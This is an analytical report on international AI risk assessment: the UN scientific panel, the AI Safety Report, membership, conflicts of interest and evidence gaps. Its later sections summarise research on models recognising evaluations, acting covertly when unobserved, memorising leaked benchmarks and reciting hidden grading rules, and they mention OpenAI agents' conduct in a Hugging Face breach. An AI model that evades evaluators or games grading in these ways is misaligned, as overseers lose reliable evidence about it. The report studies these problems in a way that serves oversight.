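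Bengio, as chair, is ultimately responsible for the content. He leads more than 30 writers, who have full discretion over what they include. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel of nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Australia's representative was Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The nominees comment on a draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers then decide which comments to accept.

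This arrangement lets the writers publish findings that a participating government dislikes, but it also means that no government has to stand by them. The Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. It also depends heavily on one government, which could stop commissioning new editions.

### One process or two

Before the UN had decided what kind of panel to create, Pouget and Dennis (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, argued that no single institution could do all of this work and proposed dividing it. The UN would run a broad process that closely involved governments, as the IPCC does, and would publish reports on many AI issues over a cycle of several years. Governments that had helped produce these reports would be more likely to accept them.

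Meanwhile, independent scientists would continue to write an annual report focused only on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and Dennis thought this subject needed more speed and technical depth than a process open to every government could provide. They feared that the narrower report might lose its speed, focus and independence if the UN ran both. The UN process could instead draw on the scientists' conclusions about advanced AI.

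*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a submission from Oxford University to the UN negotiations, proposed a way to give governments a say without a reporting cycle of several years. A council of 40 member states would sit alongside a committee of 15 to 20 independent experts. The experts would draft an annual report from the work of four groups, on capabilities and risks, wider impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. The group on capabilities and risks would suggest thresholds for judging how dangerous a system is, the information that mattered most in the threshold experiments.

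The council would then aim to approve the report by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough. A single government could therefore add a footnote of dissent but could not block the report, whereas it might in a body that requires consensus. The same majority, 27 of the 40 governments, could also change the text, which would let them overrule the experts and rewrite a finding. The IPCC guards against this by letting its scientists reject changes that contradict the underlying science.

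The General Assembly created a single panel of experts with a broad mandate and an annual deadline, rather than adopting either plan. Governments do not approve the report, but they can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year. Pouget and Dennis had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the findings on AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

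The UN Panel's first year partly supports this warning. Its July report covered a very large subject in few pages, and governments did not endorse the contents. However, the resolution also allows thematic briefs, which can be as narrow as the members like. The short paper on the Hugging Face breach in September dealt directly with loss of control. The members' other planned briefs, on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work, are less closely related to frontier AI.

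The UN Panel and the Safety Report both cover loss of control. Having two separate groups of experts reach the same conclusion from the same evidence could be useful, but these groups overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The UN Panel's July report also cites the Safety Report several times. A government that distrusts one therefore has little reason to treat the other as a second opinion.

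### National institutes, the OECD and NeurIPS

Some governments have their own institutes for testing AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute examines models before and after their release, and has published Inspect, a free testing tool that outside evaluators can use. In the United States, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess what the model could do.

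Officials in these two countries can therefore learn about a system before the experts who write international assessments do. But the institutes answer to their own governments, which may have good reasons to keep a result secret, especially if it concerns weapons or hacking. A network connects several institutes and could help them compare methods. The UN Panel's members consider the network one of several partial and ad hoc venues.

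The OECD works more openly. It maintains a database of AI policies and monitors AI incidents. Ho and colleagues regarded its work as an early effort to build consensus. Its members are mostly rich countries, so it cannot easily speak for the many states missing from earlier AI initiatives.

Bommasani distinguished collecting evidence from getting experts to agree on what it means. He considered the Safety Report the best available synthesis of evidence, but thought its writers had enough to do without also resolving disputes within the field. Writing before the UN Panel existed, he proposed that NeurIPS take on that task, since AI researchers respect it and more than 16,000 people attended its 2024 meeting.

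Bommasani suggested several inexpensive trials. NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, or invite papers that survey scientists' views and analyse conflicting evidence. It could also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference to help gauge whether the discussion had changed anyone's mind.

His suggested topics are narrow enough for this to be plausible. They include which tests of AI models are reliable and what should bring a model under regulation. The Biden administration required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good indicator of risk. They might agree on the strengths and weaknesses of each measure even if they still disagreed about the right limit.

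NeurIPS relies on AI companies for much of its funding and many of its participants, which makes it less suitable as a neutral forum. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest can deal with this. He also expects some researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Governments would have no role in the process, so a state whose researchers rarely attend might not see a conclusion as legitimate, even if most AI scientists accepted it.

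### The bodies compared

The table below compares the proposed Commission with the two existing AI assessments and the IPCC. Several entries for the Commission are effectively blank because Ho and colleagues did not settle those details.

| | Commission on Frontier AI (proposed) | UN Panel | Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI, and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI, and how to manage them | Climate science, impacts and ways to limit warming |
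| Who appoints the experts | Undecided; states would nominate them under the IPCC model | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Chair leads an independent writing team; governments nominate advisers | Governments and organisations nominate; scientific leadership selects |
| Who approves the report | Undecided; line-by-line approval by governments is one option | The panel's own members | Chair and writers | Governments, together with the scientists, for the summary |
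| Frequency | Undecided | Annual, with thematic briefs | About once a year, with key updates | Every six to seven years |
| Access to non-public information | None specified | No right to it | No stated right; companies review drafts | Less need, since most of the evidence is public |

The UN Panel and the Safety Report do not do everything that Ho and colleagues wanted. Most of what they leave out is work that would come before or after a review of the evidence.

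Nobody is responsible for making sure that researchers fill the gaps. The UN Panel's members identified seven areas where they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and its usefulness to people who want to make biological weapons. They can publish such a list, but resolution 79/325 gives them no means to commission the studies. Nobody has produced the shared conceptual framework that Ho and colleagues had in mind, either. The definitions in the two reports are a start, but a biologist and a computer scientist could accept all of them and still measure the same risk in incompatible ways.

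The field as a whole also has no established process for working through disagreements. The UN Panel's 40 members have to agree among themselves, and the Safety Report describes where experts differ, but neither is meant to bring the wider research community closer to agreement. Bommasani's plan for NeurIPS would address this more directly than either report does.

Governments have not agreed to treat any assessment of AI as a common starting point. The co-chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue will consult governments on "common understandings", but these will concern governance priorities, which governments could agree on without accepting the UN Panel's findings. An intergovernmental Commission could ask its members to approve a summary, as the IPCC does. It would still have no right to see what developers and national institutes know about unreleased models, unless its founders added that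 right to the 2023 design.

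## Who sits on the body, and who pays for it

Governments do not approve the UN Panel's reports, so they can influence it mainly through the choice of members and its funding. These decisions matter more in AI than in climate science because experts on frontier AI still disagree about basic questions, and two equally qualified groups could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Ho and colleagues did not settle who would choose the Commission's experts, so the UN Panel's experience is the best available guide.

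### From applicants to members

The UN invited applications to the Panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which is part of the UN secretariat. The UN looked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. It also gave "due consideration" to governments' nominees. Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

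About one in 65 applicants was selected, and UN officials did most of the selecting. The Assembly received exactly as many names as there were seats, so governments had no alternative candidates to compare. The United States, which voted against the appointments, complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. The complaint has some basis, because the UN's account lists the criteria but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them.

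At the UN, scientists could nominate themselves, but officials chose among them and governments confirmed the result. The IPCC does almost the reverse: governments give their input at the start, and other scientists make the final choice.

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men, drawn from all five of the UN's regional groups. No country may have more than two nationals on it, and China, Germany and the United States each have two. The members have 37 nationalities between them, so 156 of the UN's 193 member states have no national on the Panel. All 40 terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Unless some members serve again, the Panel will lose all its experienced members at once.

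UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 requires the members to elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they elected Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs form a bureau, or steering committee. The Panel can also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

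### Representation and frontier expertise

Ho and colleagues feared that a Commission with members from many countries would have less expertise in frontier AI and more trouble agreeing. American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Yet the Panel's limit on members of each nationality gives these two countries only four of its 40 seats.

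However, members often work outside the country they are listed under. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows eight members with posts at American universities, only two of whom are listed as Americans. The other six are listed under Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Four of the eight African members are professors in Europe or North America. The UN could therefore represent more countries without giving up as much expertise as Ho and colleagues might have feared. But researchers who built their careers abroad may not know what ministries at home need, and those ministries may not feel that the Panel represents them.

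The Panel may lose more frontier expertise by covering many disciplines than by drawing members from many countries. Its members include a philosopher, a physicist who studies space radiation and a specialist in children's rights online. The Panel needs such people because it has to cover seven domains, but this leaves fewer seats for experts on loss of control or dangerous capabilities.

Earlier designs, including the 2023 proposal, dealt with this problem by separating representation from expertise. The first draft of the UN resolution, which Morse and colleagues discuss, had two tiers. The General Assembly would have elected an advisory committee of 40 people, and the Secretary-General would have appointed a separate committee of 20 experts.

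Governments eventually settled on a single panel of 40 people, who together have to be both representative and expert. Geography became more prominent during the negotiations. In one draft from the United Nations (2025), the clause creating the Panel did not mention regional balance, while the draft of 24 June 2025 called for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "with balanced geographic representation".

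Advanced AI lacks the settled results of climate science, so the experts on a panel have more freedom to follow their own judgement. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the July report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They objected that readers could not tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the Panel's membership, though they did not doubt the members' integrity. The Panel could address this objection by publishing how it chose and ranked its topics.

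### How much say governments should have

The negotiators disagreed about whether governments should help choose the experts. Tony Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that developing countries wanted a larger part in nominations. They also wanted a limited role in guiding the Panel, which richer countries rejected. Oweke argues for involving governments because they give more weight to institutions that respond to their priorities and understand their political circumstances. Opponents can reply that governments could use any channel for guidance to pressure scientists, who must be free to report what governments do not want to hear. Oweke represented one side in the negotiations, but he accepts that too much government involvement can damage an assessment's credibility.

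In June 2025 Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital-rights organisation, warned that the draft resolution would lead to "a purely state-led selection process" and asked for a broader role for groups outside government. The open call partly met this objection, because candidates did not need a government's support to apply.

Under the final arrangement, governments can nominate candidates for the UN Panel but cannot instruct it. Member states set detailed rules for the IPCC and IPBES, but governments did not do so for the Panel. Oweke writes that they could not agree on such rules, so they adopted a vague resolution. The Panel's bureau therefore has to write the rules and apply them, including to its own members.

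Keeping governments at a distance from the Panel affects some countries more than others. Britain and the United States have their own institutes for testing AI models and can question companies on their territory. A country with no such institute or companies depends more on the Panel, and has more reason to want a say in what it studies. A modest solution would be to let governments submit questions publicly and have the Panel say publicly which ones it will take up, giving governments some influence over the Panel's subjects but none over its findings.

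### Members who work for AI companies

Negotiators agreed much more easily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, and Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind. Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, which makes business software, and is also a professor at Stanford. They are listed under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so the limit on nationality does not restrict how many members work for American companies. No member is listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic.

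The main argument for including company researchers is that they know things outsiders do not. Ho and colleagues wanted the Commission to recruit people who work at the cutting edge and can interpret the field as it changes. Morse and colleagues wrote that people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". A researcher who has trained large models may recognise that a published result is out of date or that a proposed safeguard will not work, and can often explain why without revealing a secret.

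This advantage has limits on the UN Panel. Its mandate is to review existing research, so it cannot easily base a finding on what a member knows only from work. Not all four have jobs close to the frontier, either. Tadesse's laboratory, for example, applies AI to social problems.

The argument against including company employees is that their employers gain or lose from what the Panel concludes. Oweke notes that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Employees might also soften a criticism without being told to, because they expect to keep working there.

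Employers' interests can also bias members in different directions. In September 2026, the Panel criticised the conduct of OpenAI's agents in its brief on the Hugging Face breach. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, while Microsoft has invested heavily in it. A suspicious reader could therefore accuse the members from Google DeepMind and Meta of wanting to be too harsh, and the member from Microsoft of wanting to be too lenient.

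At an event on the day the brief came out, a reporter asked Barral about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". She replied that scientists should establish what they know and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her reply is poor evidence of company influence, because Ressa, who does not work for an AI company, also criticised apocalyptic language at the event. Still, Barral is a Google DeepMind executive, so her reply could sound like a company playing down the dangers of its products, and sceptics have a reason to discount what she says.

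Critics have also accused the Panel of being too easy on companies. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the brief treated the breach mainly as a failure to align AI models with human intentions, and paid too little attention to OpenAI's responsibility for building and testing the models. However, the brief attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment" and discussed civil liability. Its focus on alignment is unsurprising, since Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, works on the subject.

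The July report raises a similar question because it uses Google DeepMind's AlphaFold as a leading example of AI's benefits. Barral's employment is a documented tie, but saying she was the reason for the example would be a weak guess, because AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it and almost any panel would have mentioned it. A public record of who drafted each passage and who recused themselves would let readers judge less obvious cases.

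Morse and colleagues proposed barring current employees of companies and governments from the main expert committee, along with consultants who earn significant sums from either. Former employees could serve. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three people with ties to industry, and companies could comment on drafts through a separate advisory council. This would let company researchers contribute what they know without taking part in the final decision.

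Such a rule would exclude more than the four members at American companies. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops its own AI models, and Román Orús co-founded the company Multiverse Computing. But the rule would miss some financial ties. Industry pays for a large share of AI research, as Oweke points out, so professors may depend on company grants even if they have never worked for a company. A ban on employees would need to be combined with disclosure of research funding.

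The UN already has another place for companies to advise it. In July 2026 the ITU was preparing the first meeting of an AI for Good Global Commission that includes the heads of Salesforce and Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic, Common Dreams reported, citing Axios. Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs it with Rwanda's president. The commission weakens the argument that companies need seats on the Panel to be heard. But Salesforce now has its chief executive on the commission and its chief scientist on the Panel.

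### Donors and the secretariat

The July report thanks four donors for money or services: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is linked to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. It did not publish the amounts, any conditions, or how much of the support was in cash. Tucker and colleagues criticised these omissions in July but stressed that they were not evidence that donors had captured the Panel.

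They also thought it awkward for a panel that warns about the concentration of AI power to rely on three rich governments and a fund whose money came from technology. Developing countries could add that the UN lets governments fund the Panel but not guide it. The Panel's members know which governments' support they need to keep, even if the donors ask for nothing.

The Omidyar donation also raises a question about a financial interest in Anthropic. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic shares, according to a disclosure by *The Guardian* quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. The disclosure does not give the size of the holding. It also does not establish that the Panel's donor owns the shares, because the donor is the Omidyar Network Fund and the disclosure names the Omidyar Network. The Omidyar Network has also funded Tech Policy Press,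 which published both articles by Tucker and colleagues, who are critics of the Panel.

On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A conflict of interest exists when someone has a private reason to prefer a particular conclusion, whether or not it affects their judgement. The UN acknowledgement described in the headline therefore supports the critics' demand for more disclosure, but it does not establish that a donor changed a finding. That would take stronger evidence, such as a donor's request followed by a change to a draft.

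The Panel's conclusions cannot show whether it is independent either. Its brief on the breach was not good publicity for OpenAI, which might suggest independence from OpenAI's funders but not from investors in Anthropic, who could have welcomed criticism of a competitor. Almost any finding about AI would suit somebody with money in the industry, so checking how the Panel reached a conclusion is more useful than asking who benefits from it.

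The secretariat could also influence the Panel, because its staff prepare meetings and help with drafts. According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They also wanted that help to come from all the UN bodies that work on AI, rather than from ODET alone. These bodies compete for responsibilities and for a shrinking pool of donations, and some lobby governments for a larger role.

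ODET nevertheless plays the central role. Its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and its staff handled coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications for the July report. Nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies, including the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the text. Those three answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, which is meant to protect the Panel's scientific independence. The UN also says that the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work and that no UN official reviews or approves its findings.

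Even with these protections, ODET helped to screen the candidates, and it coordinates the members' support staff and raises the money for their work. It also has policy aims, and the UN-based platform that the July report called promising could bring it more work. The members may have judged the platform entirely on its merits, but their view would be more credible if they had a separate secretariat.

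Tucker and colleagues proposed a firewall between ODET and the Panel's scientific work. They also suggested that donors pay into a common fund, so that nobody could connect one government's money with a particular report. A common fund would do little about the conflict of interest that arises when a donor has investments in AI companies. To address that, the Panel would need to publish who gave money and how much, or decline some donations.

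### Rules on conflicts of interest

The UN Panel's members must disclose any potential financial, professional or personal conflict of interest. As UN "experts on mission", they have also promised not to accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source, which includes their employers. This promise cannot remove their incentive to protect their jobs.

The IPCC has a standing committee that reviews its experts' declarations of interests but keeps them confidential, according to Tucker and colleagues. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database. As of July 2026 the UN Panel had not published its members' declarations. Tucker and colleagues urged it to publish them and to set up a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw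 from a discussion.

The IPCC's and IPBES's rules on conflicts of interest also have outside authority because member governments make them, although governments have interests of their own. The UN Panel's members have to regulate themselves, so outsiders have more need to see their declarations of interest. Publishing the declarations might discourage some good candidates who value their privacy, but the UN had plenty of applicants.

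When each body applies its own conflict-of-interest rules, it can miss conflicts that arise from an expert's roles on several bodies. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the British government announced in April 2025 that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. The government's first reason was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair of the Safety Report. Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research-funding programme that supports a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each of these roles may be properly governed, but argues that nobody has been shown to check them in combination. Bengio also has a position on the UN Panel. A Commission on Frontier AI would probably want many of the same experts, so its members would need to declare their roles in other assessments and funding programmes as well as their ties to companies.

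## What evidence it could use when research is thin

Even well-chosen experts need research to assess. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas a recent climate assessment had drawn on 14,000 papers. Researchers have published far more on AI risks since then, but a Commission on Frontier AI would struggle to rely on much of it and would find very little on some of the questions that governments ask.

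### How far the field has grown

The size of the field depends on what counts as safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a very broad definition. Its *The state of global AI safety research* covers subjects such as algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research.

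Newer figures in ETO's *AI safety* data cover 2019 to 2024. Authors at American organisations helped write 11,829 safety articles in that period, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.8 million articles, so the safety share is now roughly 3%. ETO changed its methods between the two estimates, which may explain some of the increase. By comparison, about 10% of AI research concerns medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

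*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a narrower definition and counts 114 safety papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2022, and 2,214 from 2023 to mid-2026. Safety papers rose from 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026, when only two of the three conferences had taken place. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found a similar rise at ten conferences, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a wider definition and reports a share of about 9% in 2022 and 12% in 2025 at leading AI venues.

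By ETO's count, the field produced four times as many articles in six years as the climate assessment drew on. The three conferences in the narrower count have accepted about a sixth as many papers since 2023 as the assessment drew on. Neither comparison is exact, because the climate scientists selected their 14,000 papers from a larger literature, and conference counts leave out the large amount of safety research that appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts. Still, a shortage of papers no longer seems to be the main constraint. The UN Panel's July report cites just under 400 sources, so its members were probably limited more by time than by the amount of research available.

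The growth has been uneven. Of the 2,328 papers in the LessWrong count, 657 are about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 26 are about policy and governance, and three are about biological risk. Biologists may publish elsewhere, and some findings are too dangerous to publish, but the imbalance is still large. *Brainrot* found that only 10 of 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to cognitive and mental health, and none studied whether people lose skills by relying on AI.

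Safety researchers also tend to study models rather than people. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers. A government that wants to know how AI is affecting its schools or labour market will get limited help from the safety literature.

### Why much of it is hard to rely on

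Many of the papers have not gone through peer review. Preprints made up 37 of the 50 papers in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, and 30 of the 58 in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), which covers the effects of AI assistants on people other than their users. The share was lower, 35 of 112, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of work on structured arguments that a system is safe. The UN Panel relies on preprints too. The July report's section on measuring AI cites 17 works, of which it lists ten as preprints and four as peer-reviewed papers.

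Peer review offers limited protection, because reviewers seldom rerun experiments. A pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found no independent verification in any of the safety papers sampled.

Results also go out of date quickly. According to the July report, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A finding about what models cannot do may therefore be wrong by the time an assessment cites it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, limits this problem by dating its conclusions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four weeks.

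Companies hold much of the evidence that would help. Private developers built 91% of the notable models of 2025, and the UN Panel's members write that government experts mostly receive only the test data that developers choose to share. Company researchers publish papers, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that they concentrated on alignment and testing and paid little attention to risks that arise after release. Outsiders have particular trouble studying those risks because they cannot see how people use the models.

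Test scores are misleading if the questions leak into a model's training data, because the model can repeat answers it has memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured this in four publicly available models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with the reference answer, and neither was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and copied a typing error.

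When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost less than two points. The correction is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, but an assessment that quoted the original averages might still have named the wrong model as the best. Testers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent leaks, but then outsiders cannot check their quality.

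Models can also detect when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Among the closed models, each company's newest did best.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a comparison in which Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar trend. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests as tests, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11% for its predecessor. Evaluators who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

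Recognising a test matters only if a model then behaves differently, and the evidence that models do is mixed. In one study, researchers changed how often models acted covertly by inserting or removing thoughts about testing in their written reasoning. In another, the same kind of change barely affected the answers of openly available models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a more worrying example. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained models to act covertly less often, but the training also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models that noticed the test.

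### What the UN Panel could not conclude

The UN Panel's members listed seven subjects on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions.

| Subject | What the evidence supports | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | AI cuts the cost of some existing tasks | Whether these savings will raise productivity across whole economies |
| Labour markets | Employment of young Americans in exposed jobs fell by about 15% relative to others; Danish data show almost no effect | The overall effect on jobs |
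| Biological and chemical misuse by non-state groups | AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents | How great the danger is, and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic |
| Environment | AI is increasing demand for energy, water and minerals | The full impact, because nobody measures it in a standard way |
| Supply chain | Production spans many countries, from mining to disposal | The full effects along the chain |
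| Governance measures | Companies and governments use dozens of them | Whether they work |
| Individuals and societies | Researchers have case studies, usage figures and documented harms | The cumulative effect on culture, autonomy and social cohesion |

The members gave these as examples, so leaving a subject out does not mean they were confident about it. Loss of control is not on the list, although the same report warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

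The gaps have different causes. On jobs, researchers have good data from some countries but reach different results, perhaps because labour markets work differently. On biological misuse, they know more about the models than about the people who might use them. According to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical misuse. But a high score does not show that a novice could use the model to make a weapon in a laboratory.

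Research on AI's effects also comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. The UN Panel's members note that economic studies focus more on large firms and formal employment. A labour ministry in a country where most people work informally may learn little from a finding about office workers in the United States, and more American studies would not change that.

### Rules for unreviewed work

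The Commission would miss much of the latest research if it used only peer-reviewed papers, so it would need a rule for weighing other sources. *Clawed and Dangerous* treats a finding as established if peer-reviewed papers agree on it, gives publications from AI laboratories an intermediate status, and treats a claim from a single preprint as provisional. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) ranks sources in four tiers, from strongest to weakest: peer-reviewed papers; workshop papers; preprints with substantial experiments; and blogs, position papers and project reports.

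Such rules are easy to apply, and they stop reviewers from presenting one unreviewed experiment as settled. But they rank work largely by where it appeared, which is a poor guide to whether anyone has checked it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* uses incident reports from OpenAI and Hugging Face only as background and leaves them out of its count of papers. If the UN Panel had done the same in its brief on the Hugging Face breach, it would have set aside accounts from the two companies that knew most about the breach.

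Replication can be faster than peer review. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated a recent study of Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model. In the original study, the model recited hidden grading rules in 23% of its attempts at a test, and its predecessor never did. In the repeat, the model recited such rules on nine of 63 tasks and its predecessor on one. The figures differed, but the newer model again recited the rules more often. A Commission could reasonably give more weight to a preprint that another team has replicated than to a conference paper that nobody has tried to repeat.

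### A shared framework and a research agenda

Ho and colleagues suggest a conceptual framework like that of IPBES, and this looks more useful now that there is more research to connect. For 2025, one count came to 744 safety papers at leading conferences and another to more than 2,000, partly because they defined safety differently. A framework could settle such differences, but nobody has written one yet, and its definitions would be controversial. Silva and Oduro argue that the usual definition of AI safety leaves out racial discrimination, and found that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. If a Commission adopted that definition, its later assessments would probably leave out racial discrimination too.

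Researchers have made more progress on a common research agenda. Singapore brought experts together in April 2025 and again in May 2026, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They came from universities, government institutes, civil society and rival companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The Consensus complements the Safety Report by setting out what researchers should study next.

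Its priorities are specific enough for a funder to use. On biological weapons, the contributors want studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, along with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Governments would need this information to narrow their uncertainty about where the danger begins. On loss of control, the contributors want tests that still work when a model recognises them, and they want developers to test open-weight models before release by retraining them for harm, as a malicious user might.

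American and Chinese experts agreed on this agenda while their countries competed over AI, which is encouraging for a Commission. But the agenda includes no funding for the studies, and its contributors can only hope that it will influence funders. Singapore AISI also warns that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The contributors consider the science on child sexual abuse images fairly mature and see the lack of common standards as the main obstacle. Getting companies to use methods that already work would help more with that problem than further research.

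### Evidence from inside the companies

National testing institutes' findings are not always made public. The British institute's comparison of the two Claude models appeared in an Anthropic document. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the American and British institutes and reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". The company therefore decides much of what an international panel can cite. The institutes' work on methods is easier to use. Two researchers at the British institute co-wrote *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark that anyone can download and apply to new models.

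Private evaluators have gradually gained more access to AI companies' models and internal information. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an Anthropic risk report, METR's staff read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

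On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

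METR is the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes Anthropic's two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish them. Anthropic could therefore withhold unwelcome findings about biological risk, one of the subjects on which the UN Panel most needs evidence.

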